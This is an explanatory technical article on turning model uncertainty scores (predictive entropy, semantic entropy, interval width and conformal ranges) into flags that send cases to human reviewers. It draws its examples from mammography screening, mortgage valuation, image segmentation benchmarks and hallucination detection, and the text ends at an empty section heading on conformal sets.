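# Predictive entropy and interval width as flags for human review

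## How a model's uncertainty becomes a request for human review

Many AI systems score how uncertain each prediction is and send the most uncertain cases to a person, who decides them. The model's answer stands in the rest. This appeals to organizations, such as screening programs and mortgage lenders, that have a model that is usually right but too many cases to check by hand.

When a model chooses among classes, such as cancer or no cancer, the uncertainty score is often predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. When the model predicts a number, such as a price, the score is often interval width, the distance between the lower and upper ends of the predicted range. A case gets a flag when its score passes a cutoff, called the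 threshold. Leaving the decision on a flagged case to a human reviewer is called deferral.

### A mammogram and a house

Dutch researchers built a full version of this pipeline for breast cancer screening and tested it on old exams. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, includes some of the cases, among them a 67-year-old woman with an invasive tumor. The model gave her mammogram a probability-of-malignancy score of 40, which was too low for a recall, so the model alone would not have recalled her. Its uncertainty score, the entropy for the most suspicious region of the images, was 0.86. That was above the threshold, which the researchers had chosen using half of the exams before evaluating the strategy on the other half. Her exam would therefore have gone to two radiologists, the ordinary practice in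 Dutch screening. Both radiologists who read it at the time had marked the breast as needing further assessment, and the program recalled her.

The malignancy score determines the model's answer, but that answer is used only if the uncertainty score is low. If this patient's uncertainty score had been low, no radiologist would have seen her images.

When a model predicts a number, the steps are much the same, though a lender may put several stages between the first score and human review. *Loan Amounts up to $500K*, a valuation rule from the US lender CMG Home Loans, covers loans from $10,000 to $500,000. The lender starts with an automated valuation model, software that estimates what a property is worth. The estimate comes with a forecast standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the model's error as a percentage of the price. If that figure is 20 or less, the lender accepts the valuation.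 If it is higher, the lender tries a second vendor's model with the same cutoff. An analyst reviews the valuation by hand only if both models fail. If the analyst cannot find the property or the figure is still over 20, the lender offers the borrower a full appraisal.

The forecast standard deviation expresses interval width in other units. Freddie Mac, the US mortgage company, tells lenders that, as a rule of thumb, a forecast standard deviation of 10% should mean that about 68% of sale prices fall within 10% of the estimate and about 95% within 20%. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) contrasts two valuations of 1 million, one with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.1 million and the other with one from 0.5 to 1.5 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, these correspond to forecast standard deviations of about 5% and 25%, so the first would pass the lender's rule and the second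 would not. The rule is still fairly permissive, since an estimate of $400,000 with a forecast standard deviation of exactly 20% passes with a 95% range of roughly $240,000 to $560,000.

Using one cutoff for two vendors' models also assumes that both vendors calculate the score the same way. MISMO, the US mortgage industry's standards body, standardizes the calculation of a related measure, the confidence score, in its *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance* (2025).

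### Four outcomes

Whether a flag was worth raising depends on whether the model's answer was right, which nobody knows at the time. Since an answer can be right or wrong, and flagged or not, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model's answer is wrong | Model's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Correct flag | False alarm |
| **Not flagged** | Missed error | Correct pass |

The uncertainty score correctly flagged the 67-year-old's exam, but in the same Dutch data it failed to flag an error on the exam of a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Her malignancy score was 30 and her uncertainty score was 0.57, which counted as certain, so under the hybrid strategy she would have gone home without a human reading. Radiologists also found the case hard. At the original screening, the first saw nothing wrong, the second found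 the breast suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

A false alarm here differs from a false positive. If the model recommends recalling a healthy woman, its answer is a false positive, but a flag on that answer is correct, because the model was wrong and a person got the chance to fix the error.

Almost no price estimate is exactly right, so counting errors in numerical predictions requires a tolerance. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, uses a tolerance that is usually zero for classes and above zero for numbers. If a model values a house at $400,000 and it sells for $430,000, a tolerance of 10% makes the valuation correct and a flag on it a false alarm. With a tolerance of 5%, the valuation counts as an error and the flag was correct. The number of false alarms for numerical predictions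 therefore depends on the tolerance someone chose.

To fill in the table, the operator also has to store the model's answer on flagged cases, even though a reviewer decides them, and find out the correct answer on unflagged cases, which no person examined. That may mean waiting for a house to sell or, for a mammogram, waiting to see whether a cancer appears before the next screening.

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and the threshold flags 200 cases, of which 30 are wrong. The review rate, the share of cases flagged, is 20%. Coverage, the share the model decides alone, is the other 80%. There are 30 correct flags, 170 false alarms, 20 missed errors and 780 correct passes. Flag precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, is 15%, and error capture, the share of all errors that are flagged, is 60%. The error rate among the cases left to the model is 2.5%,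 compared with 5% across all cases. In the Dutch mammography study, coverage was much lower, at 38%.

"Coverage" has a second meaning. Statisticians who work on prediction intervals use it for the share of true values that fall inside the predicted range, as *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* does. A valuation model could have 95% coverage in that sense even if a cautious lender reviewed every house.

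### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions it gives an 80% probability are right. A lender can test ranges against Freddie Mac's rule of thumb by taking past valuations with a forecast standard deviation of 10% and counting how many sale prices fell within 10% of the estimate. Sale prices are a better benchmark than appraisals because the model's estimates should follow the market more closely than they follow appraisers' opinions.

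Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch study, gives this as the reason for not relying on the malignancy score itself as a measure of certainty. The miscalibration is not always large. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, compared seven types of model that classify ovarian tumors in ultrasound images. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This error ranged from 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points on patients from hospitals seen in training, and from 3.2 to 7.3 points on patients from other hospitals.

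A score is useful for flagging only if it differs between right and wrong answers, and good calibration does not guarantee that. About 9 in 1,000 of the Dutch exams involved a cancer. A model that gave every woman a 0.9% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated on that population, but it would give every exam the same entropy, so no threshold could pick out the ones it gets wrong.

Calibration also limits flag precision. If a calibrated model chooses between two classes and always picks the likelier one, each answer has at least an even chance of being right. So on average at least half of its flags will be false alarms, wherever the threshold is.

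### Uncertainty flags and risk alerts

Most research on alarms is about risk alerts, which mark a case because the model predicts something bad. In the reader study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, for example, radiologists working with AI saw a score for the whole exam and prompts marking suspicious findings on the image, each with its own score. An uncertainty flag differs from these prompts because it marks the model's prediction as uncertain, without indicating whether the patient is ill.

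A woman with an obvious tumor would set off a risk alert but no uncertainty flag if the model was confident. Under the Dutch strategy, she would be recalled without any radiologist looking at her images. Across the Dutch exams, cancer was about as common without an uncertainty flag (9.8 per 1,000) as with one (8.6 per 1,000), with overlapping confidence intervals, so a radiologist would have been wrong to take the flag as a hint of cancer.

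False-alarm rates from the older research on risk alerts do not carry over to uncertainty flags. When most risk alerts are false, the main reason is often that the bad event is rare. The false-alarm rate for uncertainty flags depends on how often the model errs among its least certain cases, which varies with the model and the threshold. Findings about reviewers' attention are more likely to apply. Someone who opens fifty flagged cases and finds nothing wrong in forty-five of them is in a similar position whether the flags signal risk or uncertainty, and could well develop alert fatigue, a decline in how carefully or how often people respond to alerts.

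Even so, the fatigue might take another form, because a nurse can silence a monitor and carry on, but somebody still has to make a decision about a flagged mammogram. If reviewers can see the model's answer, the easiest response is to approve it, which looks more like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If they cannot see it, as when a fresh pair of radiologists reads the exam in the usual way, they cannot simply approve it, and fatigue would have to affect how well they read the exam.

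### Where the doubt comes from

Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, use the standard division between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the case itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but will not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

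House prices illustrate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The trade publication Appraisal Buzz compares two neighborhoods where the average home has about the same most probable price. A single developer built one of them over two years, and its prices are close together. The other grew through many developments over many years, and its prices vary widely. A valuation model will have more aleatoric uncertainty in the second neighborhood, however many past sales it is trained on, because houses that look alike in the records sell for different amounts. The model will have epistemic uncertainty about a house in a place where almost no similar houses have sold, and a few dozen comparable sales would reduce that uncertainty considerably.

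A human can sometimes help with both kinds of uncertainty, because the first is irreducible only given the information that the model receives. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a feature may be missing, and the mortgage lender AmeriSave notes that automated valuations may leave out repairs, the condition of the property and special features. An appraiser who walks through the house can see a new roof or a damp basement, which explains some of what was noise to the model. The remaining noise, from things like how badly one particular buyer wants the house, is as unpredictable for the appraiser as for the model. With the unusual house, the appraiser may have valued similar properties elsewhere or know which distant sales make a fair comparison, but they may also be unable to value it any better than the model.

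A reviewer usually cannot tell from the flag alone which kind of uncertainty caused it. Suppose several versions of a tumor classifier assess the same ultrasound image. If every version gives a 50% chance of malignancy, the average is 50%. If half give 99% and the other half 1%, the average is still 50%, so its entropy is also the same. In the first case, the image is ambiguous to every version. In the second, the versions disagree, which suggests that training has not settled the question. Konuk and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty by treating the average entropy of the individual versions as the aleatoric part and the remainder of the average prediction's entropy as the epistemic part, but they caution that this split rests on strong assumptions.

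### From rejected characters to learning to defer

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at Burroughs, published a rule for when such a machine should refuse to identify a character, and he published a second paper on the subject in 1970. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both. Chow's rule rejects a character when the probability of its most likely identity falls below a threshold, which is set by the losses assigned to errors and rejections. In the 1970 paper, rejected characters go to a rescan or to manual inspection, and Chow acknowledges that some of them would have been read correctly. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) recast the reject option as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, and the error rate on those cases.

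None of this takes much account of the reviewer. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) criticizes rejection methods in general for this, and Madras, Pitassi and Zemel had already proposed a remedy, "learning to defer", in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In the older approach, every case the model passes on carries the same fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues replace that constant with the reviewer's expected error on the case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. It should ordinarily pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model's uncertain answer is still the better one to use. The Dutch screening strategy and the lender's cutoff are both of the older type, because the model's uncertainty alone settles who decides each case, regardless of how well the reviewer handles cases of that kind.

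## Predictive entropy: what it measures and how well it ranks errors

Predictive entropy turns a model's probabilities for the possible answers into a single number. For n classes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where a class with zero probability adds nothing. The quantity −log₂ p is large when p is small, so it works as a measure of how surprising an outcome would be. Entropy is the average surprise to expect if the model's probabilities are right. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, which multiply every value by 0.69 and leave the order of cases unchanged, so anyone copying a threshold has to check the unit.

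Suppose a classifier gives a mammogram a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of showing cancer. The normal class contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 bits and the cancer class contributes 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332 bits, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. The entropy would be 0.08 bits at 99% and 1%, and 1 bit at 50% each, which is the maximum for two classes. For n classes the maximum is log₂ n, which is 2 bits for four classes and 6.6 bits for a hundred.

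### Entropy and the chance of error

With only two classes, entropy, the top probability and the margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities) all rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, because each depends only on how far the probabilities are from 50–50. An operator who can review a fifth of the cases will therefore flag the same fifth with any of these scores. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) reports perfect agreement between the rankings on images of the retina.

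With three or more classes the scores can disagree. If the probabilities are calibrated, the chance of error is one minus the top probability, and entropy does not always follow it:

| Probabilities | Margin | Entropy | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.37 bits | 40% |
| 0.9, and 0.1 shared equally by 99 other classes | 0.9 | 1.13 bits | 10% |

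A threshold of 1.1 bits would flag the second and third predictions but not the first, which is the most likely to be wrong. The third has higher entropy than a coin toss because the remaining 10% of its probability is spread over 99 unlikely classes.

Chow's rule avoids this problem because it uses the top probability. When all errors are equally serious and the probabilities are calibrated, no other ranking catches more errors for a given number of reviews. Entropy may still help in practice because real probabilities are not perfectly calibrated, and the way a model spreads the remaining probability across the other classes may contain information about errors that the top probability misses.

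### Where the probabilities come from

A neural network classifier produces one raw score per class. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 1.20 bits. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy to 0.64 bits. So a network whose raw scores are too far apart is overconfident, and its entropy is too low.

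Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, which the developer fits on held-out cases. With two classes, this changes the entropies but not their order, so the same fifth of the cases gets flagged. With three classes, the order can change too. For example, at a temperature of 2, the prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.46, 0.27, 0.27), while (0.5, 0.5, 0) stays the same, so the two swap places when cases are ranked by top probability.

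A developer can average several predictions for the same case instead of relying on a single softmax output. There are three common ways to obtain these predictions.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and runs each case many times, using a slightly different network each time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, based an entropy score on such runs and tested it on newsgroup posts. Accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.92 when human experts took over the most uncertain 30% of predictions. If the 0.92 covers all the posts and the experts made no mistakes, the flagged 30% contained 14 of the 22 errors in every 100 predictions.

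A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Test-time augmentation instead uses one network and alters the input. To find blood vessels in retinal photographs, Maganti (*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, 2026) used the original image, two mirror images and three rotations, then realigned the outputs and averaged them. Rotating a photograph does not change which structures are vessels, so a prediction that changes with the rotation is unstable.

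All three require extra computation. On one graphics processor, Maganti measured 0.08 seconds per image for a single pass, 0.86 seconds for the six altered copies, 2.65 seconds for 30 dropout passes and 3.90 seconds for an ensemble of five networks.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

Konuk and colleagues' split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty divides total entropy, which is the entropy of the average prediction, into two parts:

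total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the members disagree, and it is zero when they all give the same probabilities. In the earlier ultrasound example, total entropy is 1 bit whether every member gives 50% or half give 99% and half give 1%. In the first case, all of it is average member entropy. In the second, each member's entropy is only 0.08 bits, so mutual information makes up the other 0.92. Most real cases fall in between. Four members that give 90%, 70%, 60% and 20% have a total entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.76 is average member entropy and 0.21 is mutual information.

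The choice between total entropy and mutual information as a flag matters most when all the members are unsure. A threshold on mutual information alone would not flag the ultrasound image when every classifier gives 50%, although the model has an even chance of being wrong about it. Total entropy flags the image in both cases. Mutual information is better for finding inputs where more training data might fix the problem.

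The score that Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues call "ensemble disagreement" in *DEGRE* is the entropy of the average prediction, so it is highest when four members all give 50%, even though they agree. They feed this score and the top probability into a small extra network, which learns from held-out cases to predict when the ensemble is wrong. They measure success by the error rate among the cases the model keeps, averaged over every level of coverage. Across twelve sets of medical images, ensembles of five with the extra network averaged 0.0027 on this measure, against about 0.0068 for ensembles with standard recalibration.

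Some of that gain is hard to interpret. On a two-class task, entropy is a function of the top probability, so the extra network's two inputs carry the same information. The network can beat a plain threshold only by learning that some more confident predictions are riskier than less confident ones. One of the largest improvements, from 0.0334 to 0.0089, came on detecting bleeding in head scans. The rejection rates for that task are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 scans, very few to show such a pattern.

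### Grading a score

Researchers usually grade an uncertainty score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so an operator cannot tell from it how many flags will be false alarms.

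AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, while an operator uses only one. Suppose a model gets two cases out of ten wrong and a reviewer has time to check two. One score ranks the two errors third and fourth. Each error outranks six of the eight right answers, so the AUROC is 0.75, but the reviewer sees neither error. Another score ranks the errors first and last. Its AUROC is 0.5, but the reviewer catches one error.

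### The segmentation benchmark

Maganti and Gowda designed their October 2026 benchmark to test for this gap. In segmentation, a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as vessel or background, so each pixel is a case that can be right or wrong. The benchmark pairs four public datasets, covering retinal vessels (DRIVE and FIVES), skin lesions (ISIC) and colon polyps (Kvasir), with different network designs to make nine settings. Besides AUROC, it measures error capture at a 20% review budget, which is the share of all wrong pixels found among the 20% of pixels with the highest scores.

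No method of producing the score won everywhere. These are the AUROC figures when the score is mutual information:

| Dataset | Dropout, 6 passes | Dropout, 50 passes | Augmentation, 6 copies | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.799 |
| FIVES | 0.859 | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| Kvasir | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.907 |

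With equal numbers of passes, augmentation beat dropout in all 24 comparisons, by 0.035 on average. When dropout had 50 passes and augmentation had six, dropout matched augmentation on DRIVE and beat it on FIVES. The ensemble was significantly better than augmentation on FIVES and ISIC, significantly worse on DRIVE, and about equal on Kvasir. DRIVE is by far the smallest dataset, with 16 training images and 20 test images.

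In two-class segmentation, the uncertainty score that needs the least computation did well. It is the distance of each pixel's predicted probability from one half, and it requires no extra passes. The variation across augmented copies ranked errors better than this single-pass score in seven of the nine settings, but by a small average margin, and ranked them worse in the other two. On DRIVE, the best score from repeated passes beat the best probability score by 0.022. A developer would have to decide whether that gain is worth several times the computation.

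A developer who chose between these scores by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer errors at the 20% budget in four of the nine settings. The margins between the scores on AUROC and on error capture were only moderately correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

Calibration was an even poorer guide to how well models ranked their errors, since models with higher calibration error were not consistently worse at it across the settings. In Maganti's April paper, for example, temperature scaling raised the dropout model's calibration error slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043, but left its AUROC at 0.722, because rescaling two-class probabilities does not change how entropy ranks the pixels.

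The October benchmark also revises one of the April results. In April, augmentation had an AUROC of 0.881 on DRIVE against 0.722 for dropout, but Maganti had applied dropout only just before the network's last layer. Maganti and Gowda found that this placement understates dropout's performance. Dropout in several layers, with just six passes, had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.85 on DRIVE, and augmentation led by only about 0.02.

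In the April paper's best result, deferring a quarter of pixels cut the error rate among accepted pixels by 79.5%, from 6.4% to 1.3%. That works out to an error capture of about 85% and a flag precision of about 22%, so nearly four in five flagged pixels were correct. On two other retinal datasets that the model had not trained on, segmentation quality dropped noticeably, but the ranking held up, with AUROC staying above 0.83.

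In the October findings, results also depended on how the review was organized. When Maganti and Gowda switched from single pixels to larger units such as blocks or connected regions on DRIVE, the best score changed in 63% of the combinations they tried. It changed in 57% when they changed which errors counted, for instance only missed vessels. On Kvasir, with the same network and dropout score, error capture was 46% with fixed 16-by-16-pixel blocks and 80% when the reviewer received the highest-scoring patches of similar size.

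They also trained a small model on held-out images to predict errors from the uncertainty score, the probability and features of the surrounding pixels. At the 20% budget, the model raised error capture in 16 of 18 comparisons. The gains were largest where the original score was weak. In one Kvasir setting, capture rose from 58% to 87% with dropout, but by only about one point with augmentation, which already captured 92.5%. When a model trained on one dataset or network was applied to another, it did significantly worse than one refitted on the new setting in nine of 18 transfers, and better in four.

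Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to rank. Two people traced the vessels in the DRIVE test images and disagreed on about 5% of pixels, nearly all of them within two pixels of a vessel's edge. The scores separated these disputed pixels from the rest fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.81. But within the disputed pixels, no score predicted better than chance where the model's label differed from the reference. This is unsurprising, because the reference there is one person's judgment of a blurry edge.

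Error capture in this benchmark assumes that a reviewer corrects every flagged pixel that is wrong, but no human reviewers took part. A pixel budget is also only a rough measure of review time. Flagging 20% of the pixels in every photograph gives 80% coverage, but a reviewer still has to open every photograph.

### Entropy in generated text

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token entropy is the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over all the steps in the answer.

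However, token entropy measures uncertainty about each next token, while an answer is right or wrong as a whole. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that a model can keep its token entropy high by varying plausible next words that all lead to invalid reasoning. A model asked for the capital of France may also split its probability between starting with "Paris" and "The capital", which raises the entropy of the first token although both openings lead to the same correct answer.

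Small models can have the reverse problem, with almost no token entropy even when they are wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes models that answer multiple-choice questions in two to five tokens and give each token a probability above 0.999. Their wrong answers, like their right ones, have an entropy below 0.001 bits, and the fitted threshold is practically zero.

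Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the meaning of an answer instead of its wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question and used a second language model to group them (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, *Nature*). Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. The researchers then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computed the entropy over the groups. When the probabilities are unavailable, as with some commercial models, a simpler version uses each group's share of the samples.

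Suppose we sample ten answers to a question about when a bridge opened. Five give 1932, three give 1930 and two give 1934. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.49 bits. If all ten gave 1932 in different wordings, the semantic entropy would be zero. Entropy over the exact wordings would be 3.32 bits in both cases, as long as no two answers were worded identically.

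With few samples, the score can take only a few values. In one example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?*, five samples from a very small model gave the answers D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 1.92 bits, the highest possible for five samples and four options. This exceeded the threshold of 1.343 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B. Five samples can produce only seven different entropies, and the threshold falls between two neighboring values, 0.97 and 1.37, so in effect the rule flags a question when the samples contain at least three different answers.

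The same model had a token entropy of 0.000 bits when it answered D. If it had given D nearly all the probability, five draws from those probabilities would almost certainly all have been D. The samples must have come from a flatter distribution, perhaps because of a higher sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. A semantic entropy score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a threshold fitted under one setting may not suit another.

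### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ten samples per question. The five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple arithmetic problems. They left out the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the sampled wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

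The method is meant to detect what the researchers call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. When they asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method misses false answers that the model repeats every time. In a pilot for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), all ten samples were identical for about 12% of false answers.

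Grouping by meaning can also cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. These answers agree for most purposes, but the second implies the first and not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### Tests from 2026

Later comparisons have been less consistent. Two of them compared semantic entropy with a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which needs no extra samples. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used the average negative log-probability of the tokens. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used perplexity, which is the exponential of that average and so ranks answers in the same order. Both studies tested four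 open models. The AUROC figures are averages for the first study and ranges across models for the second.

| Test | Samples | Semantic entropy | One-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues, trivia | 10 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Phillips and colleagues, biomedical questions | 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Phillips and colleagues, medical exam questions | 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues, question answering | 5 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.67–0.76 |
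| Li and colleagues, mathematics | 5 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Li and colleagues, writing code | 5 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.54–0.68 |

Semantic entropy was clearly better in the first study and mostly worse in the second. Fewer samples may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Li and colleagues also scored the same five samples by simple overlap in wording, and on question answering this score beat semantic entropy for all four models. The samples evidently contained information about errors that the grouping discarded.

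Grouping may be especially difficult for short answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) found semantic entropy close to chance on two sets of four-option questions when a language inference model grouped the answers. Such a model is probably a poor tool for comparing bare option labels, which a program can count. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other features.

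Results also depend on the language model. On the trivia questions, Phillips and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.75 for Google's Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. For Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. A small classifier trained on Qwen's internal state did better, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.84 for semantic entropy, and combining the two raised it to 0.91. However, somebody has to mark several hundred answers as right or wrong to train the classifier.

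The widest comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three older open models and found none that was reliable throughout. The ranking of the scores on one task barely matched their ranking on another, with an average agreement of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The plain probability of the whole answer was among the stronger scores on average and takes almost no extra computation.

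In one of the tested settings, where a Llama 2 model had to stick to a supplied text, answer length was the best signal of unsupported statements, with an AUROC of 0.75. Such statements appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. A developer who tests an entropy score on long answers should therefore check that it ranks errors better than word count does.

### The cost of repeated sampling

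Semantic entropy with ten samples requires generating ten more answers to each question and comparing them. The method of Farquhar and colleagues checks each new answer against one member of every existing group, in both directions. This takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree and 90 if they all differ, so the questions that most deserve a flag also take the most computation to score.

In a news item from the University of Oxford, Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is easier to accept for a medical question that would otherwise take up a doctor's time than for software, where a system may have to score thousands of functions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) calls repeated sampling prohibitive at that scale. In the studies it cites, the number of samples dropped from 25 to 10 and then to 5 as models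 became more expensive.

To save compute, one can train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether semantic entropy would be high. This avoids repeated sampling once training is over. In tests by Phillips and colleagues, the classifier had a lower AUROC than sampled semantic entropy on trivia (0.75 instead of 0.83) and on biomedical questions (0.72 instead of 0.76). On the medical exam questions, its AUROC fell to 0.61, slightly below the one-pass score.

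## Interval width: flags for numerical predictions

When a model predicts a number, such as a price or a temperature, its uncertainty score usually comes from a range around the prediction, because the model has no list of classes to spread its probability over. How well the range's width works as a flag depends on how the developer builds the range.

### Building the range

A neural network can predict a variance along with each estimate. Developers often train it to minimize

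(y − m)² / 2v + ½ log v

where y is the true value, m is the estimate and v is the predicted variance. A larger v softens the penalty for a miss in the first term but increases the second. On average the total is lowest when v equals the mean squared error for cases of that kind. If errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

Quantile regression estimates the two ends of the range directly. To find the 95th percentile of sale prices, training applies a penalty of 0.95 for every dollar by which a price exceeds the estimate and 0.05 for every dollar by which it falls short. The total penalty is smallest when 5% of prices are above the estimate. A second estimate, at the 5th percentile, gives the lower end of a 90% range, which need not be symmetrical.

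Ensemble spread is the standard deviation of the predictions from a deep ensemble. Like mutual information, it covers only epistemic uncertainty and is zero when the models agree. To include aleatoric uncertainty, a developer can add the average of the models' predicted variances to the variance of their predictions. For example, if two models predict $380,000 and $420,000, each with a standard deviation of $30,000, the ensemble spread is $20,000 and the combined standard deviation is √(30,000² + 20,000²), or about $36,000.

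Any of these ranges can turn out too narrow. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using the model's actual errors on held-out cases.

### Conformal intervals

In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, the developer trains a model on one part of the data and records the size of its errors on the rest. Suppose the rest contains 99 houses and the developer wants 90% ranges. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is $40,000, the range for each new house is its estimated price plus or minus $40,000. If the new house comes from the same population as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than $40,000.

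This guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its errors don't follow a bell curve. But every range is $80,000 wide, so a threshold of $70,000 flags every house and one of $90,000 flags none. Measuring errors as percentages gives expensive houses wider ranges in dollars, but it doesn't solve the problem because every range is still the same percentage of its estimate.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) keeps the guarantee but lets the width vary. Its method, CQR, starts with ranges from quantile regression. It then scores each held-out case by how far the true value fell outside its range. If the value fell inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearest end. With 99 held-out cases, the 90th smallest score becomes the correction. A correction of $5,000 extends every range by $5,000 at each end, and a negative correction shrinks every range.

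The conformal correction is the same for every case, so it doesn't change the order of the widths. An operator who reviews the widest fifth of the ranges will flag the same cases with or without it. The correction fixes the coverage, but the quality of the flags depends on the underlying quantile regression.

An older method scales each interval by the predicted size of its error. Romano and colleagues point out a weakness in this method, which is that the prediction has to be learned from training errors, and a large network may have reduced those almost to zero. They compared the methods on eleven datasets, aiming for 90% coverage. The average widths below are multiples of the typical size of the quantity predicted.

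| Method | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Scaled by predicted error | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| CQR | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Quantile regression alone | 2.23 | 1.49 |

All the conformal methods covered about 90% of true values. Quantile regression on its own covered 92.6% with random forests and 88.5% with neural networks. CQR's shorter ranges at the same coverage suggest that it widens ranges where needed, although average width does not directly test whether the widest ranges have the largest errors. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026), from atmospheric science, also presents CQR as the remedy for fixed width.

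### Conformal sets for classes

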